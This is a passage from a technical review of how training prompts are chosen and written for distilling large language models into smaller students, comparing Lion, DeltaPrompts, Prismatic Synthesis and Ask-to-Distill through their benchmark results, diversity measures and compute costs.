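The equal mixture did best on two of the three tests, and the 2:1 mixture did best on BBH. Both beat the all-hard version on all three, which is some evidence for including easy prompts. But the differences are small. The equal mixture led the all-hard version by 2.0 points on AGIEval and 1.2 on BBH, while the limited number of questions alone produces standard errors of about 1.3 and 0.8 points for a difference between two models.

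The scores on the two reasoning tests are also close to what guessing would give, and some are lower. This may be because the marking compared only the first capital letter of a response with the correct option. Taken literally, this rule would mark "The answer is B" as wrong. The way the models worded their answers may therefore explain part of the difference between mixtures and part of Lion's lead over Vicuna.

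The all-hard run comes closest to isolating the contribution of the easy prompts, but it also changes the instructions used to write new prompts. Under those instructions, a new prompt based on a hard one should have the same subject and type of task, while one based on an easy prompt should have the same subject but be "even more rare". The mixture could have helped because half its prompts were unusual, rather than because they came from easy ones. Using the same instructions for both groups would separate these explanations.

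"All hard" also describes only the 18,000 new prompts. Every version of the student first trained on the 52,000 unfiltered Alpaca prompts, so none of these runs tests a student trained only on hard prompts from the start.

A second experiment kept the equal mixture and changed the lead that makes a prompt hard:

| Threshold | Open-ended | AGIEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 89.6 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
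| 0.5 | 92.2 | 23.5 | 29.8 |
| 1.0 | 93.8 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| 1.5 | 94.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 |
| 2.0 | 92.2 | 24.6 | 31.3 |

At a threshold of zero, every prompt on which the teacher does at least as well as the student counts as hard, which probably includes most of the cache. The lower scores at this threshold suggest that the size of the gap is useful for choosing prompts. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline above 1.5 to less diverse hard prompts, but they report no measure of diversity. Raising the threshold also moves prompts with moderate gaps into the easy group, so it changes both halves of the mixture.

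### ChatGPT as the judge of the gap

Lion can sort prompts only as well as ChatGPT can score answers. Averaging the scores over both answer orders cancels a constant preference for whichever answer comes first, but it doesn't correct a preference for ChatGPT's own style, which would inflate the teacher's lead. ChatGPT may also miss its own mistakes. If the student is right and the teacher wrong, ChatGPT could mark the prompt as hard, and the student would then train on the teacher's bad answers to similar prompts.

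Lion can also mistake a hard prompt for an easy one, and this becomes more likely as training proceeds. Jiang and colleagues cite Gudibande and colleagues, who found that models trained on ChatGPT's responses copy its style well but improve less on harder tasks. A fluent, detailed but wrong answer from such a student could get nearly the same score as the teacher's, and Lion would then treat the prompt as easy.

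Lion's results suggest that two models can get similar ratings even when one is much weaker. The larger Lion model got 98.4% of ChatGPT's rating on open-ended prompts but only about 73% of ChatGPT's accuracy on the two reasoning tests. This is only indirect evidence about the judge inside the loop, because the prompts differ and that judge is ChatGPT, while GPT-4 gave these ratings. When questions have short final answers, comparing those answers avoids much of the problem.

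### Easy prompts in later work

Later experiments give a clearer reason to worry about hard-only training. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the test results of thousands of language models. They assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

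This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. They sorted each of six data sets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time with SFT, and tested them on the other nine. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. They improved less, and sometimes got worse, as the difference in difficulty grew. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made the main model, Qwen2.5 14B, worse at easy ones.

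Kordi and colleagues used small groups of between 76 and about 1,200 questions each, and did not train on mixtures. They found a problem that easy prompts might solve, but did not test whether adding them solves it. Zheng and colleagues did test a mixture, using images. They removed the very hardest examples and sampled the rest across difficulty, which clearly worked better than choosing the hardest examples.

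*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a different result with reinforcement learning. It trained each model on one of five difficulty levels and tested it on equal numbers of problems from all five. Models trained on the two hardest levels did best overall and could still solve simple problems. Reinforcement learning may disturb existing skills less than SFT does because it trains on the model's own responses, but the two studies also differ in their data and in how they define difficulty.

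The remedy most like Lion's also comes from reinforcement learning. When a model solves a problem on every attempt, all its responses earn the same reward, so the rewards can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing such problems entirely made training Xiaomi's MiMo model unstable. The developers instead moved solved problems to a separate pool and drew from it 10% of the time, which stabilised training. This share is much smaller than Lion's half, and its purpose is to keep training stable rather than to widen the range of topics.

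Easy questions may also need a different kind of response. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a student learned short answers to easy questions and long reasoning for difficult ones. It scored 38.9% on GPQA Diamond, 1.3% better than a student that learned long reasoning for every question. That lead is at most three of the benchmark's 198 questions, but the student did at least as well with long reasoning in only 36% of its training responses.

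A student learns very little from some easy prompts. Jung and colleagues found that a student trained only on zero-delta prompts soon stopped improving, however many it was given. The student may still have had something to learn from many of Lion's easy prompts, because they are not necessarily zero-delta. The teacher may lead by almost 1.0 on an easy prompt, and ChatGPT then writes a rarer version of it.

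## Writing new prompts: DeltaPrompts and Prismatic Synthesis

Lion accepts a new prompt if its wording differs enough from earlier ones, without checking whether the student has anything to learn from it. Two later methods also have a language model write many candidates, but filter them more strictly. Prismatic Synthesis keeps a new problem if the pool contains few similar ones, measuring similarity by how problems affect a model in training. DeltaPrompts keeps a new question if the student and teacher answer it differently. Such strict filtering is practical because the model can write more prompts to replace the rejected ones.

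### Diversity measured on gradients

Embeddings tend to group mathematics problems by theme and wording. *Prismatic Synthesis* instead compares the changes that training on each problem would make to a model. If a model takes one small training step on example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by an amount roughly proportional to

g(z) · g(z′)

where g is the gradient of the loss on each example. When the two gradients point the same way, training on one example helps with the other. When they are at right angles, it has almost no effect. A developer who doesn't know what problems the student will face can therefore prepare it for more of them by choosing examples whose gradients point in many directions.

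The team's diversity score, G-Vendi, turns this idea into a number:

1. Give a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, each problem with its written solution, and compute the gradient of its loss on the solution.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Multiply it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, which shrinks about half a billion numbers to 1,024 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
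4. Compute the Vendi score, using the dot products of these shortened gradients as the similarities.

Two problems whose gradients have a similarity of 0.8 get a score of about 1.4, so they count as little more than one problem.

Jung, Han and colleagues tested the score on sets drawn from their pool of mathematics problems and from a second, equally large pool for natural-language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained more than 300 models in all. These are the rank correlations between each measure and accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks:

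| Measure | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.751 | 0.806 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.736 | 0.664 |
| Variety of skills, as labelled by a language model | 0.812 | – |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 |

G-Vendi did best on both tasks, though its lead over embeddings was small for language inference. Perplexity, often used as a proxy for difficulty, predicted better models on one task and worse models on the other.

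The correlations may be lower among the sets a developer would compare. The team deliberately built some very uniform sets by collecting close neighbours of a few examples, and a wide range of diversity makes a strong correlation easier to find. The correlation also depends on the small model used. On sets of 10,000 mathematics problems, it was 0.898 with the usual model and 0.909 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but only 0.772 with a version of the usual model that had no instruction training.

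G-Vendi also needs a solution to every problem, so it suits SFT better than OPD, where the student writes new responses throughout training. And it works only for comparing sets of similar quality, since a set of varied but wrong solutions could score well.

Because the gradient depends on the solution, different solutions to one problem can add to the score. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from 500 problems with many responses each as from 16,000 with few. The extra responses may have added variety that counting prompts doesn't measure.

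### Keeping problems from sparse clusters

*Prismatic Synthesis* uses gradients to decide which new examples to keep. It repeats three steps:

1. Sort the examples in the pool into clusters by their gradients, with one cluster per hundred examples.
2. Show a language model five examples from the pool and have it write a new one.
3. Add the new example to the pool only if it falls into one of the smaller half of the clusters.

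Suppose a pool has 500 problems in clusters of 400, 60, 30 and 10, and a model writes new problems that fall into the clusters in the same proportions. If the developer keeps every new problem, the effective number of clusters stays at about 2.0 however many the model writes. If the developer keeps only those in the two smallest clusters, 500 new problems add 30 to the third cluster and 10 to the fourth, and the developer discards the other 460. The pool then has clusters of 400, 60, 60 and 20, and the effective number rises to about 2.3.

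For mathematics, the team started from 94,000 existing problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote new problems, and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered each one three times. The team kept a problem if at least two of the answers agreed, and removed any that resembled a test question. The final set had about a million problems with solutions, and SFT on it produced PrismMath-7B.

PrismMath-7B averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, averaged 72.8%, and PrismMath-7B beat it on six of the seven. OpenThinker2-7B, trained on 1.14 million examples from the same teacher, averaged 72.4%. More varied prompts may have made up for PrismMath-7B's much smaller teacher, but the models also differed in their training data and solution checks.

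A closer test compared the gradient loop with two other ways of writing problems. The team wrote up to 100,000 problems by showing the model examples, and up to 100,000 more by also giving it a random persona. Personas helped in sets of fewer than 5,000 problems, but accuracy levelled off with both methods at around 50,000 to 100,000. With the gradient loop, accuracy kept rising beyond 100,000. This is good evidence that rejecting common kinds of problem helps, although the team did not extend the other two methods to a million problems.

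The language-inference results were more one-sided. A classifier trained on 515,000 synthetic examples averaged 74.3% on eight unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 66.2% after training on 943,000 examples from three standard data sets. It did better on all eight, and gained most (12.3 points) on HANS, a test for reliance on superficial cues in sentence structure. But a 72-billion-parameter model wrote and labeled the synthetic examples, and the team did not train the classifier on examples from the same model without the gradient loop. The gain could therefore come partly from that model writing better examples than those in the standard data sets, with or without the loop.

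### How DeltaPrompts writes questions

Prismatic Synthesis controls diversity but doesn't check whether the student already answers like its teacher. DeltaPrompts, by Jung and colleagues, instead rejects every prompt with zero answer divergence and relies on its generation method to keep prompts varied. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, writes all the questions in two stages.

In the first stage, called seed-guided generation, the teacher receives an image with an existing question about it, plus a second image with no question, and must write a harder question about the second image. The seeds were the four chart and document data sets described earlier, plus three sets of questions about photographs, such as street scenes. The images also came from existing collections. The team removed near-duplicates and the 3.1% of images that resembled any in the test benchmarks.

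The second stage, skill-guided generation, aims at the student's weaknesses:

1. Take a question with non-zero divergence, one response from the student and one from the teacher, with different final answers.
2. Have the teacher compare the responses and name the skill that the student lacked, in a short phrase.
3. Repeat this for the whole pool to build a list of missing skills.
4. Give the teacher ten random skills from the list, a question from the first stage and a new image, and have it write a harder question that needs at least one of the skills.

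The skill for the student that misread percentiles from a curve was "Spatial mapping of CDF values to x-axis quantiles". One question written from such skills is how many monitors have their centre in the rightmost 30% of the picture.

In step 2, the instructions describe the teacher's response as correct and the student's as incorrect, although the procedure has no answer key. If the student was right, the teacher will invent a weakness to explain a mistake the student did not make. Such errors probably do limited damage, since each question uses ten skills and must pass two checks.

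In the first check, the teacher answers each new question 16 times, and the team keeps the question if at least half the answers agree. This removes many ambiguous or unanswerable questions, but a question still passes if the teacher makes the same mistake every time. The second check measures answer divergence and rejects zero-delta prompts. The final set has 110,000 questions from the first stage and 90,000 from the second.

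### What each stage contributed

The yield in this table is the share of prompts with non-zero divergence, and the diversity score is the embedding-based Vendi score of those prompts, measured on samples of 10,000:

| Source of prompts | Yield | Diversity after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data sets | 0.31 | 108.19 |
| Seed-guided generation | 0.44 | 128.64 |
| Skill-guided, with first-stage questions as examples | 0.57 | 142.47 |
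| Skill-guided, with existing questions as examples | 0.46 | 127.33 |

Each stage produced more usable prompts than the one before, and more varied ones. When Jung and colleagues skipped the first stage (last row), skill-guided generation did about as well as seed-guided generation, which suggests that the list of skills added little without better example questions.

The team did not try running seed-guided generation a second time, with first-stage questions as the examples and no list of skills. If this had also reached a yield near 0.57, the skills would have been unnecessary. It might well have come close, because both stages ask for a question harder than the example. A second round would therefore start from harder questions and produce even harder ones, which are more likely to expose a gap.

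### Accuracy after training

The team trained the student, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on all 200,000 prompts by OPD. It then filtered the same prompts for a second pair of models, GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and trained that pair's student on the 154,000 prompts that still had non-zero divergence. The table shows average accuracy on four chart and document benchmarks and on six that use photographs.

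| Student | Charts and documents | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 67.92 | 46.92 |
| Qwen, after | 72.89 | 54.12 |
| GLM, before | 69.47 | 49.75 |
| GLM, after | 73.06 | 55.53 |

The Qwen student improved on all ten benchmarks, but unevenly. Accuracy on the easy part of VisualProbe, a test of finding small details, rose from 34.8% to 51.8%, which accounts for about 40% of the average gain on photographs. VisualProbe's training questions were among the seeds, so it is close to the training data. The standard errors are mostly below 0.3 points, but they appear to reflect variation between repeated tests of one trained model, not between training runs.

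The GLM result shows that the questions are useful beyond the pair of models the team wrote them for. It also fits a simpler account, that the pipeline finds questions that are hard for most models of this size. Such questions should transfer well to another family of models, unlike questions that target one student's particular weaknesses.

These gains are measured against the same student before distillation, so they don't show that new prompts are better than old ones. To compare the two, Jung and colleagues trained the student separately on 10,000 prompts from DeltaPrompts and on 10,000 random prompts from the existing data sets. DeltaPrompts gave clearly better results. Adding 10,000 of the rejected zero-delta prompts doubled the size of the set but lowered accuracy.

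The comparison omits 10,000 existing prompts with non-zero divergence, the most relevant alternative for a developer with a disagreement filter. It therefore can't rule out that the advantage of DeltaPrompts over random prompts comes entirely from rejecting zero-delta prompts, not from writing new ones. The team had already assembled such a set of existing prompts, balanced for diversity, for an earlier experiment.

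### Out-of-domain tests

A narrow training set should do most harm on tasks unlike those it contains. The team tested this on MathVista (mathematics with pictures), LogicVista (visual puzzles) and MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images):

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MathVista | LogicVista | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.12 | 56.64 | 53.41 |
| 10,000 existing prompts | 79.05 | 56.24 | 53.64 |
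| 10,000 from DeltaPrompts | 81.05 | 58.04 | 53.75 |
| All of DeltaPrompts | 81.74 | 61.97 | 56.30 |

Training on existing prompts lowered the student's MathVista score by two points, while training on the same number of new prompts barely lowered it. With the full set, the student improved on all three tests. Jung and colleagues credit both the divergence and the diversity of the new prompts, but the runs changed both at once. Random existing prompts were at least as diverse by the embedding score as the filtered DeltaPrompts, so greater diversity probably doesn't explain the difference at 10,000 prompts.

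A similar pattern appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a student model that does not generate long reasoning. For SFT, the teacher generated four responses to each prompt.

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Charts and documents | Photographs | MathVista | LogicVista | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.85 | 47.82 | 77.24 | 57.21 | 42.14 |
| SFT, existing prompts | 67.52 | 49.50 | 74.50 | 55.05 | 41.10 |
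| SFT, DeltaPrompts | 71.57 | 55.04 | 75.20 | 57.27 | 47.74 |
| OPD, DeltaPrompts | 69.32 | 55.17 | 77.70 | 58.87 | 46.34 |

SFT on existing prompts lowered all three out-of-domain scores. SFT on DeltaPrompts lowered only the MathVista score, and OPD on the same prompts lowered none. Both the prompts and the training method therefore affected how much out-of-domain performance the student lost.

### Prompts the teacher cannot answer consistently

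The consistency check discards questions, so Jung and colleagues tested whether a stricter or looser version would work better. They trained the student on 10,000 questions about photographs that the teacher answered the same way all 16 times, and on 10,000 for which fewer than half of the teacher's answers agreed. All the questions had non-zero divergence.

The unanimous questions, on which the teacher always gives the same answer, did slightly worse than the usual mixture. For these questions, a non-zero divergence almost always means that the student sometimes gives a different answer. The usual mixture also contains questions on which both models' answers vary and their counts differ by chance. Removing these false positives brought no gain, so they probably did little harm, or else the stricter rule also removed useful questions.

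The inconsistent questions lowered accuracy. In mathematics, by contrast, Hou and colleagues got their best results from problems that neither model could solve. This may be because the prompts are hard for different reasons. A competition problem has a definite answer, and a teacher that fails to reach it can still correct many of the student's steps. A machine-written question about a photograph may have no definite answer, for example if it asks how many objects there are when some are partly hidden. The teacher's corrections then push the student towards one guess over another.

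### Filtering still made the prompts less varied

DeltaPrompts raised the average answer divergence from 0.11 to 0.38, but filtering the new prompts still reduced their diversity:

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data sets | 141.67 | 108.19 | −24% |
| DeltaPrompts | 162.46 | 136.38 | −16% |

The final set is much more varied than the filtered existing prompts, but slightly less varied than the existing prompts before filtering. Most of the improvement comes from starting with a wider pool. The filter also removed a smaller share of the diversity, perhaps because it had fewer prompts to reject.

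Some of the greater diversity of DeltaPrompts may come from its broader subject matter. The existing prompts in this comparison concern charts and documents, whereas DeltaPrompts also covers photographs. If its scores include both kinds of question, adding photographs would have raised diversity even if the teacher had written unimaginative questions about them. Separate scores for the chart questions would show whether DeltaPrompts is also more diverse on the same subject.

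The scores also suggest that the two stages of generation overlap. Combining two sets of very different questions usually gives a higher score than either alone, but the finished set scores 136.38, between the first stage (128.64) and the second (142.47). The skills thus seem to have changed the mix of questions more than they added new kinds.

All of these figures are based on embeddings. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, embeddings ranked a set with many themes above one with many kinds of reasoning. The DeltaPrompts pipeline chooses images and skills at random and has no step that favours rare kinds of question. A developer could add one by keeping a prompt only if it has non-zero divergence and falls into a sparse cluster.

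### Rewarding disagreement and diversity together

Sun and colleagues built both aims into the training of the question writer. Their method, Ask-to-Distill, starts with a copy of the student and trains it by reinforcement learning to write questions. For each question, the original student writes one response and the teacher scores its tokens. The writer's reward has three parts:

- Signal: multiply disagreement by compatibility at each position, as in the score for learnable disagreement. Add up the results and divide by the square root of the response's length.
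- Length: reduce the reward by up to 30% as the response approaches the maximum length.
- Diversity: group the 64 questions in each batch by wording, and reduce a question's reward by its group's share of the batch.

The penalty removes a quarter of the reward for a question in a group of 16 similar ones, but less than 2% for a question unlike all the others. Without it, the writer could earn a high reward by repeating one question that reliably exposes a gap.

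The trained writer then produces 20,000 questions, and the team removes faulty ones and near-duplicates before OPD. The table compares these questions with those from an untrained copy of the student and with the real questions that had the most disagreement. Scores are averages over the benchmarks from the earlier comparison with the full collection.

| Task | Student | Untrained writer | Top 20% of real questions | Trained writer |
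|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 41.1 | 44.1 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.2 | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.8 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B, smaller teacher | 33.5 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B, larger teacher | 29.5 | 32.2 | 35.7 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 19.8 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Customer service | Qwen3-4B | 37.3 | 40.9 | 41.9 |

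The DeltaPrompts experiments lack this comparison between writing and filtering. The trained writer, which had learned what to aim for, beat the filter in all seven cases and also beat the full collection of real questions, while the untrained writer lost to the filter in all seven.

Removing the diversity penalty lowered the R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B student's accuracy by 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME and 6.0 points on the 2025 AIME. Each test has only 30 problems, but accuracy also fell on the 2026 AIME. This is the most direct evidence from the experiments on written prompts that pursuing disagreement without protecting diversity harms a student.

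### The cost of checking each prompt

Checking a new prompt takes much more compute than writing it. At the yields reported for DeltaPrompts, producing 110,000 prompts from the first stage and 90,000 from the second requires about 410,000 candidates. Each model answers every candidate 16 times, which comes to about 13 million responses, half of them from the 235-billion-parameter teacher. Training used four student responses per prompt, or 800,000 in all. Selecting the prompts therefore took roughly 16 times as many responses as training on them, not counting candidates that failed the consistency check.

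Higher yields reduce the number of responses needed for each usable prompt. The developer needs about 103 when filtering existing data, 73 with seed-guided generation and 56 with skill-guided generation. A developer who reuses the prompts for another pair of models doesn't have to write new ones, but still has to check them with that pair. If the team again drew 16 responses from each model, filtering the 200,000 prompts for GLM took another 6.4 million responses.

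Prismatic Synthesis needs a similar amount of compute, because its loop needs a solution to calculate a gradient, so the developer has to generate at least one long solution even for a problem that the loop rejects. Checking questions takes much less compute in Ask-to-Distill, whose writer trained for 60 steps on 64 questions each, which takes only 3,840 student responses. But Ask-to-Distill has to train a new writer for each pair of models, and it doesn't measure disagreement on the 20,000 questions that the writer finally produces.

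For OPD in mathematics, a much simpler way of writing questions may be enough. Li and colleagues used a short instruction naming the subject to ask the teacher for questions, then removed only duplicates and badly formatted ones. With 64 of these questions, the R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B student reached 56.6%, compared with 56.4% for about 17,000 real problems. A Qwen3-1.7B student reached 49.2%, compared with 47.4%. However, eight random real problems already matched the full collection for both students, so these tests could hardly reveal an advantage for better questions. Charts may be different, since a student that misreads them needs practice reading them.

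### What the teacher does not think to ask

In DeltaPrompts, the teacher identifies the missing skills and writes the questions, and the consistency of its answers determines which questions are judged sound. The set therefore cannot include a kind of question that the teacher never generates. The images also limit the set. They come from collections that other people assembled, so a type of chart missing from those collections will also be missing from the new questions.

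The seeds matter too. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes synthetic sets of grade-school problems made from 0.1% to 10% of the GSM8K training problems (roughly 7 to 750 seeds). The measured diversity of each set correlated with the accuracy of a small Llama model trained on it, so a developer can use the measurement to spot a narrow set before training.

Using a stronger model to write the questions does not fully solve the problem. In one code experiment, Sun and colleagues also had the teacher write questions. Before the teacher was trained to do this, its questions worked better than the untrained student's on two of three benchmarks, but neither untrained model's questions worked as well as the trained student's. Training the teacher also helped, but its questions still did not consistently beat the trained student's.

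### Disagreement changes as the student learns

DeltaPrompts measures divergence only once, before the student is trained. A prompt that exposed a gap at the start may become zero-delta later, and adding zero-delta prompts lowered accuracy in the team's test. Jung and colleagues limit the problem by using each prompt only once. But with 128 prompts per update, the student gets about 1,560 updates, so the measurements are well out of date by the last prompts. The team suggests measuring again during training and writing new prompts for the gaps that remain.

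Sun and colleagues tried something close to this with the Qwen3-4B student and its larger code teacher. After each round of OPD, they trained the question writer against the improved student and started the next round with new questions. Average accuracy on three code benchmarks rose from 29.0% to 40.5% in the first round, then only to 40.8% in the second and 41.0% in the third, even though they reported the best checkpoint from each round.

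The teacher scored 55.6%, so the student still had more to learn. The remaining gap may be mostly what Wang, Lu and colleagues call incompatible disagreement. New questions would not reduce this kind of disagreement much, because the student would still rarely write the tokens the teacher prefers.
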